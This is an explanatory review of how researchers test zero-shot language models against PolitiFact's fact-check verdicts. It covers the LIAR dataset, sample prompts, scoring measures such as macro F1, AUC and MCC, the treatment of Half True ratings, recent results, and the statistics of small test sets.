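# Zero-shot language models as judges of fact-checked political claims: results and limits of the tests

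## Fact-checkers' verdicts as a test for language models

Fact-checking organisations are newsrooms that check public figures' statements against the evidence and publish verdicts on how true they are. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. Since about 2023, researchers have given these models statements that fact-checkers have already rated, asked for a rating, and counted how often the two ratings match.

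A model that matched fact-checkers' verdicts well would be useful, because there are few fact-checkers. PolitiFact, the American organisation whose verdicts supply many of these tests, has about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, its chief correspondent Louis Jacobson told the journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected PolitiFact's whole archive from its launch in 2007 to October 2024. It held 25,224 items, or roughly four a day for all of American politics.

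### What PolitiFact publishes

PolitiFact began as a project of a Florida newspaper and now belongs to the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists. Its staff look for statements to check in speeches, advertisements, interviews and social media posts. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, wrote that they choose statements that rest on a verifiable fact, which excludes opinions, skip obvious slips of the tongue, and prefer claims that matter and that other people are likely to repeat. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, wrote that a person or party with a run of inaccurate statements tends to get checked more. The archive is therefore far from a random sample of political speech, and the share of false claims in it is a poor guide to the share elsewhere.

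A reporter researches the claim and writes an article that proposes a rating. Three editors then discuss it with the reporter, who has no vote, and choose a rating from a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. Jacobson told iMEdD that the editors usually agree without voting. The last column below gives the number of claims with each rating in the main test set that DeVerna and colleagues drew from the archive.

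| Rating | PolitiFact's definition | Claims in the test set of DeVerna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with "nothing significant missing" | 639 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but "needs clarification or additional information" | 910 |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or "takes things out of context" | 907 |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression" | 929 |
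| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and "makes a ridiculous claim" | 821 |

The fourth rating was called "Barely True" until July 2011. Adair (2011), in *A change in the meter*, explained that readers thought the old name put too much weight on "true"; the definition stayed the same. PolitiFact still uses the scale and gave Donald Trump a Pants on Fire rating as recently as August 2026.

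Four of the six definitions depend on what a statement leaves out. Anyone trying to reproduce a Half True rating has to know the omitted facts and guess how heavily three editors weighed them. A few house rules complicate the task further. The speaker bears the burden of proof, so a claim that nobody can support may presumably get a low rating even if nobody can refute it. A statement that makes several assertions gets one overall rating, and the rating reflects the information available when the person spoke.

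### From verdict to test item

To make a test item, a researcher keeps the claim, the name of whoever made it, and the verdict from a PolitiFact page, and removes the article with the evidence. For example, one Facebook claim, which PolitiFact rated False, was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on farmland that Bill Gates owns. The model receives the claim and the source, "Facebook posts", and returns a label. It scores a point only if the label is "False", so an answer of "Pants on Fire" scores nothing.

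In these tests, an answer counts as correct if it matches the verdict that three editors reached on a particular day. That verdict is usually close enough to the truth, but trimming a claim's context can make it impossible to judge. In September 2009 Barack Obama said that the White Sox, a Chicago baseball team, could mathematically still reach the playoffs, and PolitiFact rated this True. Without the date, the sentence is neither true nor false. DeVerna and colleagues' prompt includes the speaker and the claim but no date.

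The best-known collection of fact-checked political claims is LIAR, which Wang (2017) assembled from PolitiFact's database in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. It has 12,836 statements, most of them from 2007 to 2016, with an average length of about 18 words and punctuation marks. Each is listed with its verdict, the speaker's party, job and home state, and the setting, such as a debate or a tweet. Earlier public sets had 221 and 300 items, too few to train a model on. LIAR was also free to download and came with a fixed split of 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for tuning and 1,283 for testing. Different teams could compare results on the same test statements, which is the main reason it became the standard set.

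LIAR keeps the old label "barely-true" for what PolitiFact now calls Mostly False. It also contains items that are not truth ratings. PolitiFact's separate Flip-O-Meter rates whether a politician has changed position, and Wang converted "full flop" into "false", "half flip" into "half-true" and "no flip" into "true". A typical Flip-O-Meter entry reads "On an early date for Florida's presidential primary", with Marco Rubio as the speaker and Full Flop as the rating, so a model given only the quoted words has no claim to judge. DeVerna and colleagues removed 298 such entries from their own collection.

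LIAR's speaker data can also give away part of the answer. The dataset lists how many statements by each speaker earned each of the five ratings below True, and the count includes the statement under test. Wang warned that researchers have to subtract that statement first. Perhaps for reasons like this, there are fewer comparable results than LIAR's fame would suggest. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024), a doctoral thesis, lists only three earlier results for the plain version of the task, which uses six labels and no speaker data. The best of them was 34.5% correct.

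Wang's subtitle calls LIAR a dataset for "fake news detection", which has caused some confusion. *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023) describes the statements as "short political news texts". *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) uses LIAR to try to separate real news from hoaxes, propaganda and satire, and counts Half True statements as real. But a LIAR item is only one or two sentences from a politician or a post. Models are also tested on collections of whole news articles, which have a headline, a publisher, hundreds of words and a style. From these, a program can often guess that an article came from a disreputable site without checking any facts. An 18-word claim about Medicaid spending has none of these clues. Scores on claims and scores on articles therefore measure different abilities, even when both papers have "fake news" in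 the title.

### Asking a model and training one

There are two ways to have a machine label statements. The older one is to train a classifier. Researchers show a program thousands of statements with their verdicts, let it adjust itself until it reproduces the verdicts, and then test it on statements it has not seen. The program learns which words tend to go with which verdicts.

Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained nine such classifiers on LIAR and got modest results. One of them, XGBoost, memorised its examples, labelling 99.9% of the training statements correctly but only 24.9% of the test statements. With the six ratings merged into two, the best classifier, a simple method based on word counts, reached 62.4%.

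The newer way is to ask. Developers take a language model and train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which gives an instruction-tuned model: one that will do a task from a description. Zero-shot means that the description is all it gets, with no worked examples and no training on PolitiFact's labels. Here is the prompt that DeVerna and colleagues used, in condensed wording and with the french-fry claim filled in:

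> You are an AI fact checker. Judge the accuracy of a claim by choosing a label from the scale below, and justify the label. You will also see who made the claim.
>
> Scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire (each with PolitiFact's definition), or Not Enough Information, if you cannot reliably apply any of the others.
>
> Instructions: 1. Use the most relevant information you have. 2. If you have too little, choose Not Enough Information. 3. Pay attention to nuances that could affect accuracy. 4. Pick the label that fits best and explain it briefly.
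>
> Originator: Facebook posts. Claim: every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on land that Bill Gates owns.

The reply has a label field and a justification field, and the scoring program reads only the label. The researchers sent each claim in a new conversation and set the model's temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, Buchholz (2023) gave LIAR's test statements to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, with a similar prompt that also demanded evidence. One claim was that Medicaid spending fell by 1.9 percent in 2012, the second fall in 47 years. The model chose "mostly-true", cited a report by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, and added that the fall came largely from lower enrolment and use. The answer looks much like a fact-check, but the model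 had no search tool and generated the citation from its training without consulting any report.

PolitiFact gave a rating of Mostly True to the claim that Bernie Sanders voted against the Brady Bill, a gun-control law. The model answered "false", stated that Sanders voted for the bill, and cited a PolitiFact article in support. Buchholz presents this as a case where the model and the fact-checkers read the same evidence differently. That seems too generous to the model, since they disagree about how Sanders voted, which is a matter of public record.

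Buchholz also compared the two methods. Curie, an older OpenAI model, classified 29.5% of LIAR's test statements correctly after training on the labelled examples, while the zero-shot model classified 26.6% correctly. Wang had found that always guessing the most common label gets 20.8%. The two methods can fail for different reasons. A trained classifier has learned how often PolitiFact uses each rating, while a zero-shot model is given only the definitions. But the fact-check itself may have been in the zero-shot model's training text, and the citation of PolitiFact in the Sanders answer makes this a real possibility.

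### Turning labels into a score

The simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = claims with the correct label ÷ all claims

The other scores look at one label at a time. For the label "false", let TP be the number of false claims that the model called false, FP the number of other claims that it called false, and FN the number of false claims that it called something else. Then

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

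recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision answers the question "when the model calls a claim false, how often is it right?", and recall answers "how many of the false claims did it find?". F1, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all K labels, so that a rare label weighs as much as a common one:

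macro F1 = (F1 of label 1 + … + F1 of label K) ÷ K

When most claims are false, macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, can rank models more sensibly than accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false. A model that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 for "false" is about 0.95, from a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, but its F1 for "true" is 0 because it identifies no true claims. Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.47. A model that correctly labels 80% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones has a lower accuracy, 80%, but a higher macro F1, about 0.66.

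AUC, the area under the ROC curve, needs a degree of confidence from the model and not just a label. Suppose the model gives every claim a number s, higher for claims that it rates more likely to be true. Pair each of the m true claims with each of the n false ones:

AUC = (pairs in which the true claim has the higher s + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (m × n)

If two true claims get scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that always answers "false" gives every claim the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the proportion of false claims in the set.

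None of these scores reflects how far off a wrong label is. Calling a True claim Mostly True counts the same as calling it Pants on Fire. Wu (2021), in *Rating Facts under Coarse-to-fine Regimes*, trained a classifier on PolitiFact statements and found that its wrong answers clustered next to the right ones. Wu suggested using mean absolute error instead, which numbers the ratings from 1 to 6 and averages the distance between the model's rating and the verdict. This is reasonable, but it treats the step from False to Pants on Fire, which depends on whether the claim is ridiculous, as equal to the step from Half True to Mostly False.

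### What people want the scores for

People want to use these scores to compare models, to advise people who ask a chatbot whether something is true, and to justify software that labels claims without a person checking them.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of fact-checkers' verdicts. If every model gets the same claims, prompt and scoring, a few dubious verdicts will hurt them all about equally, and the ranking can be informative even if the scores themselves are not. The claims must be identical, however, because scores on different sets of PolitiFact claims cannot be compared. Wu's classifier scored an F1 of 61.4% on six labels, about double what others have managed on LIAR, although the claims came from the same website and the training set was of similar size. Wu does not explain the gap.

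Advice to users depends on how high models actually score and on whether the test resembles what users do. DeVerna and colleagues gave models only the claim and its source because they take this to mirror typical use, and they advise everyday users to be cautious. But hardly anyone gives a chatbot definitions of six ratings before asking about a claim, and most people would be content to hear that the claim is basically right or basically wrong. A poor six-way score may therefore make a model look worse than its users would find it.

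Automatic labelling is the most demanding use. Errors reach the public directly, and the number of true claims labelled false depends on how many of the incoming claims are false. If the model above, which is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims, checked 1,000 claims of which 100 were false, it would catch 80 of the false ones but also mark 180 true ones as false. Its accuracy would still be 80%, so that figure alone would not reveal the problem. News organisations are experimenting with AI nonetheless. DeVerna and colleagues note that the fact-checking site Snopes is trying out its own chatbot. According to iMEdD, PolitiFact already uses AI in an internal system for rating claims, although its published ratings still go through three editors.

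## Tests in which the model sees only the claim

In the simplest test, the model gets the claim, sometimes with the speaker's name, but no search tool or documents, so its answer can draw only on its training. These tests cost little, and many teams have run them. Reported scores range from about 20% to more than 90%. Models have improved over the years, but much of that range comes from how researchers group the labels and which measure they report.

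### The first results, from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

In Buchholz's zero-shot test, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the correct one of LIAR's six labels for 26.6% of claims. That beats random guessing, which is right about 17% of the time, and always giving the most common label, though not by much. Wang's 2017 classifier, a neural network trained on LIAR, had reached 27.0% from the wording of the claims and 27.4% with the speaker's details added. The general-purpose model therefore came within a percentage point of Wang's, but both were wrong on more than 70% of claims. A fine-tuned Curie model did a little better, at 29.5%, but Buchholz paid $111.27 for the fine-tuning and $2.00 for the zero-shot run.

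Small changes in the set-up can move such scores by several points. Roslan and Mohd, in *Performance Comparison of Zero-Shot and Two-Shot Prompting in Detecting Fake News*, also tested GPT-3.5-turbo on LIAR statements and got only 22.0%. Their prompt listed the six labels without defining them, while Buchholz's included PolitiFact's definitions. That may explain the gap, although they also drew their own sample of statements. On a sample from a larger PolitiFact collection, the same prompt got 28.6%. Adding two worked examples raised the scores to 22.6% and 29.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since two examples (one Pants on Fire, one Mostly True) don't show where the other four labels begin and end.

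The most quoted early result comes from *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking* (Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, 2023). According to DeVerna and colleagues, the paper found that GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the verdicts were reduced to true and false. With all six labels, GPT-3 was right on 47% of the Mostly True claims and only 10% of the True ones. The model can therefore seem fairly capable or hopeless, depending on which figure is quoted.

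*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) tested whether text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, labels claims better when it reasons first. The model received four worked examples and then LIAR's test statements. Its F1 was 27.0% with a plain prompt and 23.7% with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for written reasoning before the label.

One of their examples shows how that can happen. The claim was that Donald Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes". The model wrote, without evidence, that Trump had given speeches as president proclaiming his love for war. It skipped the part about nuclear weapons and answered "true". The fact-checkers rated the claim Half True. Trump had said he loved war "in a certain way", and his remark about nuclear weapons was that Japan might be better off having them. Zhang and Gao read 40 of the wrong answers that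 the chain-of-thought prompt produced on a similar set of claims from Snopes, and found invented facts in 43% and skipped points in 60%.

Hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS) has the model split a claim into smaller claims and then ask itself a series of questions about each one. After every question, the model must state whether it is confident of the answer. If it is not, the program sends the question to Google and pastes the top result into the prompt. The model chooses a label only at the end. HiSS scored 37.5% on LIAR, while the best trained classifier in the comparison scored 29.5%.

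HiSS uses worked examples and a search engine, so its result is neither zero-shot nor claim-only, though it is often cited as proof that better prompting is enough. Zhang and Gao also ran HiSS without search on the Snopes claims, which have three labels. It scored 49.8%, against 48.5% for the plain prompt and 53.9% for the full method. Splitting the claim into parts gained about one point by itself, and most of the improvement came from Google search.

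The 37.5% is also hard to compare with other scores. Zhang and Gao averaged precision and recall separately over the labels, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The result is never lower than ordinary macro F1 and is sometimes much higher. For example, DeVerna and colleagues tested a small Llama model that had an average precision of 0.43 and an average recall of 0.21. Its F1 would be 0.28 by Zhang and Gao's method, but its macro F1 was 0.14.

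### Thirteen models on PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna and colleagues released the largest claim-only test in November 2025. They took half of each year's claims from PolitiFact's archive, 12,306 in all, then halved that sample because some of the models are expensive to run. Dropping the claims on which any model returned an error left 6,137. The cheaper models scored almost the same on the larger sample. Thirteen of the 15 models can answer without searching the web, and the table shows eight of these. Its last two rows give the scores that guessing would get, calculated from the number of claims with each rating.

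| Model (developer) | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.38 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.32 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.31 | 31% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 0.25 | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.23 | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | 0.20 | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 0.14 | 20% |
| Always answering "False" | 0.08 | 31% |
| Random choice among the six ratings | 0.16 | 17% |

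These scores are poor. A program that always answered "False" would be right more often than GPT-4o, and among the models in the table only o1 beat that program by a clear margin. On macro F1, which heavily penalises such a program, most models did better than random guessing, but the smallest Llama model did worse.

The test's rules probably lowered the models' accuracy by a few points. The models could answer "not enough information", but PolitiFact has no such verdict, so that answer always counted as wrong. A model that declines whenever it is unsure therefore scores lower than one that guesses, sometimes correctly.

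DeVerna and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models do better. Developers train these models to work through intermediate steps before answering, a more thorough version of what Zhang and Gao did with a prompt. In comparisons with ordinary models on macro F1, o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini scored 0.01 higher than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

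The study's average gain of 0.06 covers only the three models that improved. With the fourth included, it is about 0.04. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, where the study's lead author works, presents 0.06 as the average for reasoning models in general. The broad conclusion still holds for models of that generation, with o1 as a partial exception. Reasoning can help a model weigh the facts it has, but most of PolitiFact's ratings depend on what the speaker left out, and a model that never learned those facts cannot work them out by reasoning. DeVerna and colleagues argue that models are limited mainly by missing information. Ordinary models reached a macro F1 of up to 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's articles in the prompt, which fits that view.

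A better-worded prompt might have brought out knowledge that the models do have. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each rating, with 20 wordings of the same prompt, some formal and some chatty. The labels changed fairly little across wordings. On a different task, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording alone.

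Liu's measure may overstate how well the prompts agree on PolitiFact, though. For graded labels, it gives two prompts partial credit when their answers are close, so answers one step apart on a six-step scale count as 80% agreement. It gives no partial credit when the task is sorting questions into types. Even so, better wording seems unlikely to have turned a macro F1 of 0.26 into a good score. However, Liu held the content of the prompt fixed, so the experiment does not show whether adding PolitiFact's definitions matters, which is the main difference between Buchholz's prompt and Roslan and Mohd's.

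The conference version of the study by DeVerna and colleagues appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covers the same 15 models, none newer than March 2025.

### How 70% and 0.2 can describe the same model

A model can be 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims and still have an F1 of 0.2, as a simple example shows.

Take 600 claims, 100 for each of the six ratings, and count the top three ratings as true and the bottom three as false. Suppose that a model puts 70% of the claims on the correct side. Suppose also that it has no feeling at all for the differences within a side, so it picks one of the three labels there at random. Its two-way accuracy is 70%. Its six-way accuracy is

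0.70 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23

For each rating, the model labels about 23 of the 100 claims correctly, so recall is 0.23. It also uses each label 100 times, so precision is 0.23 as well. The F1 of every label, and therefore the macro F1, is also 0.23. If the model picked the right label half of the time when it had the right side, its six-way accuracy would rise to 35%, but its two-way score would not change.

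Readers cannot calculate how well a model separates true claims from false ones from its six-way accuracy alone. A model with a six-way accuracy of 23% could choose the correct side only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and find the exact label in 47% of the cases where it chose the correct side. Readers also need the full count of which labels the model gave to which claims. DeVerna and colleagues deposited their results for each label in a public repository but printed them only for their best and worst runs, so the article alone does not show how its models would have done on true versus false.

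The Stanford summary points out that the six-way test is much harder than a true-or-false judgement. The two-way score is a better measure of whether a model can warn someone about a false claim, provided the two categories are sensibly chosen.

### What to do with Half True

Researchers who reduce PolitiFact's six ratings to two must decide where to put Half True. PolitiFact's definition is no help, because a Half True claim is both partly accurate and misleading. The decision affects the test more than one might expect.

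Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, give the share of each rating in a set of 13,581 PolitiFact claims: 14.8% True, 18.8% Mostly True, 19.8% Half True, 17.0% Mostly False, 19.2% False and 10.6% Pants on Fire. If Half True counts as true, the true side has

14.8 + 18.8 + 19.8 = 53.4%

of the claims. If it counts as false, the true side shrinks to

14.8 + 18.8 = 33.6%

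and the false side grows to about 67%. A program that always gives the more common answer would score 53% on the first version and 67% on the second, without any knowledge of politics. Some researchers could also leave the Half True claims out, which gives 58%. The same sums for the sample of DeVerna and colleagues, which runs to 2024 and has many more False ratings, come out higher throughout.

| Treatment of Half True | Score from always giving the more common answer, 13,581 older claims | The same, 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024 |
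|---|---|---|
| Counted as true | 53% (always "true") | 60% (always "false") |
| Counted as false | 67% (always "false") | 75% (always "false") |
| Left out | 58% (always "false") | 70% (always "false") |

An accuracy of 70% can thus be 17 points better than guessing or five points worse, depending on how researchers treat Half True ratings and on the mix of claims they test. The "nearly 70%" that Hoes and colleagues reported means little without knowing both, and news reports and later papers seldom mention either.

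*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) tests the automatic labels for a tool meant to move unreliable posts down a social media feed. The researchers collected 1,165 PolitiFact claims from January 2021 to October 2024, 200 for each rating except True, for which they found only 165. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, without search, whether each claim was misinformation. They then tried every possible dividing line between "misinformation" and "not misinformation" on PolitiFact's scale, moving it up one rating at a time.

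They report F1 for each dividing line, but F1 rises as more ratings count as misinformation, whatever the model does. A program that calls every claim misinformation would have an F1 of 0.68 with the line below Half True, 0.81 with the line above it and 0.92 with only True left on the good side. For this reason Bayiz and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With "misinformation" as the label of interest, TN as the number of other claims that the model correctly left alone, and TP, FP and FN as before,

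MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The score is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for random ones, and by convention 0 for a program that always gives the same answer.

Every model had its highest MCC when Half True was counted as misinformation, although Bayiz and colleagues note that the usual practice is to count it as acceptable. The models evidently labelled a broader range of claims as misinformation than the usual practice does, including claims that mislead by omission as well as claims that are wrong. Under the usual practice, many of those labels count as errors, so the same answers receive a lower score.

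### Which labels the models get wrong

Language models rarely rate a claim True. In the test by Hoes and colleagues, GPT-3 identified 10% of the True claims but almost half of the Mostly True ones. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, the smallest Llama model correctly labelled almost none of the 639 True claims. A claim is rated True only if it leaves out nothing significant, and a model can nearly always name something the speaker left out, so Mostly True is the more cautious choice.

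Small models also tend to overuse one label. That Llama model correctly labelled 78% of the Mostly False claims, but only 17% of the claims it called Mostly False had that rating. These figures imply that it gave the label to roughly 4,300 of the 6,137 claims, or about 70%, so its answers contain very little information about any particular claim.

The distinction between False and Pants on Fire is difficult for a different reason. It depends on whether a wrong claim is also ridiculous, which is a matter of taste, and more knowledge does not seem to settle it. When GPT-4o could search the web and had summaries of PolitiFact's articles, it still labeled only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims correctly, and it seems from the figures to have called nearly all the rest False. It got at least 93% right on each of the other five ratings.

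Trained classifiers have traditionally been weakest on claims rated Half True. Hansen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on PolitiFact claims and then merged its answers into three groups. Given only the wording of the claims, BERT put 60% of those with one of the three false ratings in the right group, 48% of those rated True or Mostly True, and 29% of those rated Half True. The sizes of the groups explain part of this pattern. A program that guessed in proportion to group size would get 47%, 34% and 20% right, so BERT's advantage over guessing was 14 points on false claims, 14 on true ones and 9 on Half True.

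The same caution applies to the common finding that language models recognise false claims better than true ones. A model can achieve high recall on false claims by labelling too many claims false, which lowers its recall on true claims. This is especially clear in the newest test.

### The case for claim-only judging, and the newest test

Optimists about these systems have a reasonable argument. The models get no training for the task, no examples and no evidence, and they still do better than chance. In 2023 a model given only an instruction was roughly as accurate as a classifier trained on ten thousand labelled statements, at a cost of two dollars. OpenAI did not design GPT-4o to imitate PolitiFact's editors, and asking it for the exact step on a six-step scale hides much of what it can do. On this view the two-way results are the ones that matter, and they should improve as models learn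 more about the world.

Two-way scores that clearly beat guessing would support this. The best recent evidence comes from *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether people on X post fewer misleading things after other users publicly correct them. The researchers needed ratings for more than 2.5 million posts, more than any team of fact-checkers could provide, so they used GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026. To check its ratings, they first tested it without web search on 2,159 PolitiFact claims from September 2022 to July 2024, and repeated the test with the full-sized GPT-5.4.

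The prompt asked for a number between 0 (not misleading) and 1 (extremely misleading) and nothing else. Both models' average scores rose at every step from True to False, as they should:

| PolitiFact rating | Claims | Average score, GPT-5.4 mini | Average score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

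GPT-5.4 mini gave even True claims an average score of 0.66, so its scores are useful for comparing claims but make little sense as probabilities. The larger model spread its scores much further apart. Some of the suspicion comes from the prompt, whose list of warning signs includes missing context, unverified claims and jokes that readers might take seriously.

To get a yes-or-no answer, the researchers called a claim misleading if it scored above a cut-off, 0.86 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.742 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini correctly classified 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91% and 66%. Macro F1 was 0.70 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.73 for GPT-5.4, while a program that always answered "misleading" would get 0.48.

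Because 91% of these claims were false or mostly false, the accuracy of both models was about 89%, slightly below the 91% of that same program. Their verdicts of "not misleading" were also unreliable. GPT-5.4 cleared about 132 true claims and about 180 false ones, so a claim it cleared in this set was more likely to be false than true. With equal numbers of true and false claims, GPT-5.4's accuracy would be about 78% and the mini model's 72%. By that measure, the larger model looks better than the "nearly 70%" of 2023, but the sets of claims differ, and this one contains no Half True claims, which makes the task easier.

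The cut-offs probably make the models look worse than they are. Chuai and colleagues used the same 2,159 claims to set them just below the range that probably contains the average score for Mostly False claims, and did not try to find the best ones. They also report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.625 for the mini model, which here is the largest difference, over all possible cut-offs, between the shares of true and false claims that score below the cut-off. At the best cut-off, recall on true claims and recall on false claims therefore add up to 1.625, an average of 81%, compared with 72% at the cut-off they used. A cut-off chosen to fit these claims would do somewhat worse on new ones, but the mini model still seems to separate true from false better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

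This is decent support for the optimists, but the claims are about two years older than the models, which may have seen the verdicts in training. Nobody seems to have published a claim-only test of a 2026 model that uses all six ratings, so it is unclear whether newer models are any better at the finer distinctions that GPT-4o failed to make. The test's results on true claims also come from 201 claims, only 67 of which PolitiFact rated True.

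## How much a small test set can show

The 201 true and mostly true claims in Chuai and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4 were the ones in PolitiFact's archive for a period of about two years. On another 201 claims of the same kind, the model would have scored a little higher or lower. This variation, called sampling error, matters because many tests use a few hundred claims or fewer, and the reported gaps between models are often only a few points.

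### The margin around one score

Let p be the share of n test claims that a model labels correctly. If the claims are a random sample, the 95% interval for the model's real accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Real accuracy means the share the model would get right of all the claims the sample came from. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain that share. For a score of 70% on 50 claims, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.065, and 1.96 times that is 0.127. The interval therefore runs from 57% to 83%, and the low end is not much better than a coin toss on a two-way test.

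| Claims in the test | 95% interval around a score of 70% | Gap needed between two models that each answer a separate sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% (±13 points) | 18 points |
| 100 | 61% to 79% (±9) | 13 points |
| 228 | 64% to 76% (±6) | 8 points |
| 1,283 | 67% to 73% (±2.5) | 3.5 points |
| 6,137 | 69% to 71% (±1) | 1.6 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many claims. Even with the 1,283 statements in LIAR's test set, the 26.6% that Buchholz got from GPT-3.5-turbo has an interval of 24% to 29%. That range includes the 27.0% of Wang's classifier, so the two results don't show which system is better.

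The interval accounts only for chance in which statements were sampled. The one-point margin in the study by DeVerna and colleagues estimates how close the score is to what the models would get on PolitiFact's whole archive. Because PolitiFact does not choose statements at random, the margin does not apply to claims it would never have picked.

The simple formula also fails when a sample is very small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model labels 17 of 19 claims correctly, or 89%. The formula gives an interval of 76% to 103%, and if the model got all 19 right, the interval would shrink to nothing, as if 19 claims had proved the model perfect. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

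(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 17 out of 19, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 69% to 97%. The Wilson interval is a better choice than the normal approximation whenever there are fewer than about ten right answers or ten wrong ones. For 35 out of 50 the two methods nearly agree, with the Wilson interval running from 56% to 81% and the normal approximation from 57% to 83%.

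### Comparing two models

Telling two models apart takes more claims than measuring one, because both scores contain sampling error. If each model answers its own random sample, the number of claims that each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so a test of this size would detect a real gap four times out of five. Telling 70% accuracy from 75% takes 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 claims for each model. Telling 70% from 80% takes only about 290.

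Researchers usually do better than this, because they give both models the same claims. Claims that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the rest. Let b be the number of claims that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, and the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when

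(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) > 3.84

Suppose model A gets 280 of 400 claims right (70%) and model B gets 300 of the same claims right (75%). If A alone is right on 20 claims and B alone on 40, McNemar's test gives (40 − 20)² ÷ 60 = 6.7, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same scores on two separate samples of 400 would not differ significantly. If A alone is right on 70 claims and B alone on 90, the result drops to 2.5, and the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. When very few claims are judged correctly by only one model, an exact version of the test is safer.

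The more often two models make the same errors, the fewer claims are needed to compare them. If exactly one model is right on 15% of the claims, about 470 claims are enough to tell 70% accuracy from 75%. If their errors are unrelated, exactly one will be right on 40% of the claims, and the test needs about 1,250 again. Two versions of the same model are therefore much easier to compare than models from different developers.

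Published accuracy tables rarely include b and c, but readers can sometimes judge a difference without them. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, gave six models with web search 154 recent claims that apparently none of the models could have settled from memory. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, with 98 correct answers (63.64%), followed by Qwen3.5-122B with 96 (62.34%). For a difference of two, the formula gives at most 4 ÷ 2 = 2, whichever claims the models got wrong, so the table cannot show which is better. GPT-4o mini got 76 claims right, 22 fewer than Gemini 3.0 Flash. That difference would be significant unless exactly one of the two models was right on 126 or more of the 154 claims, which is hardly plausible.

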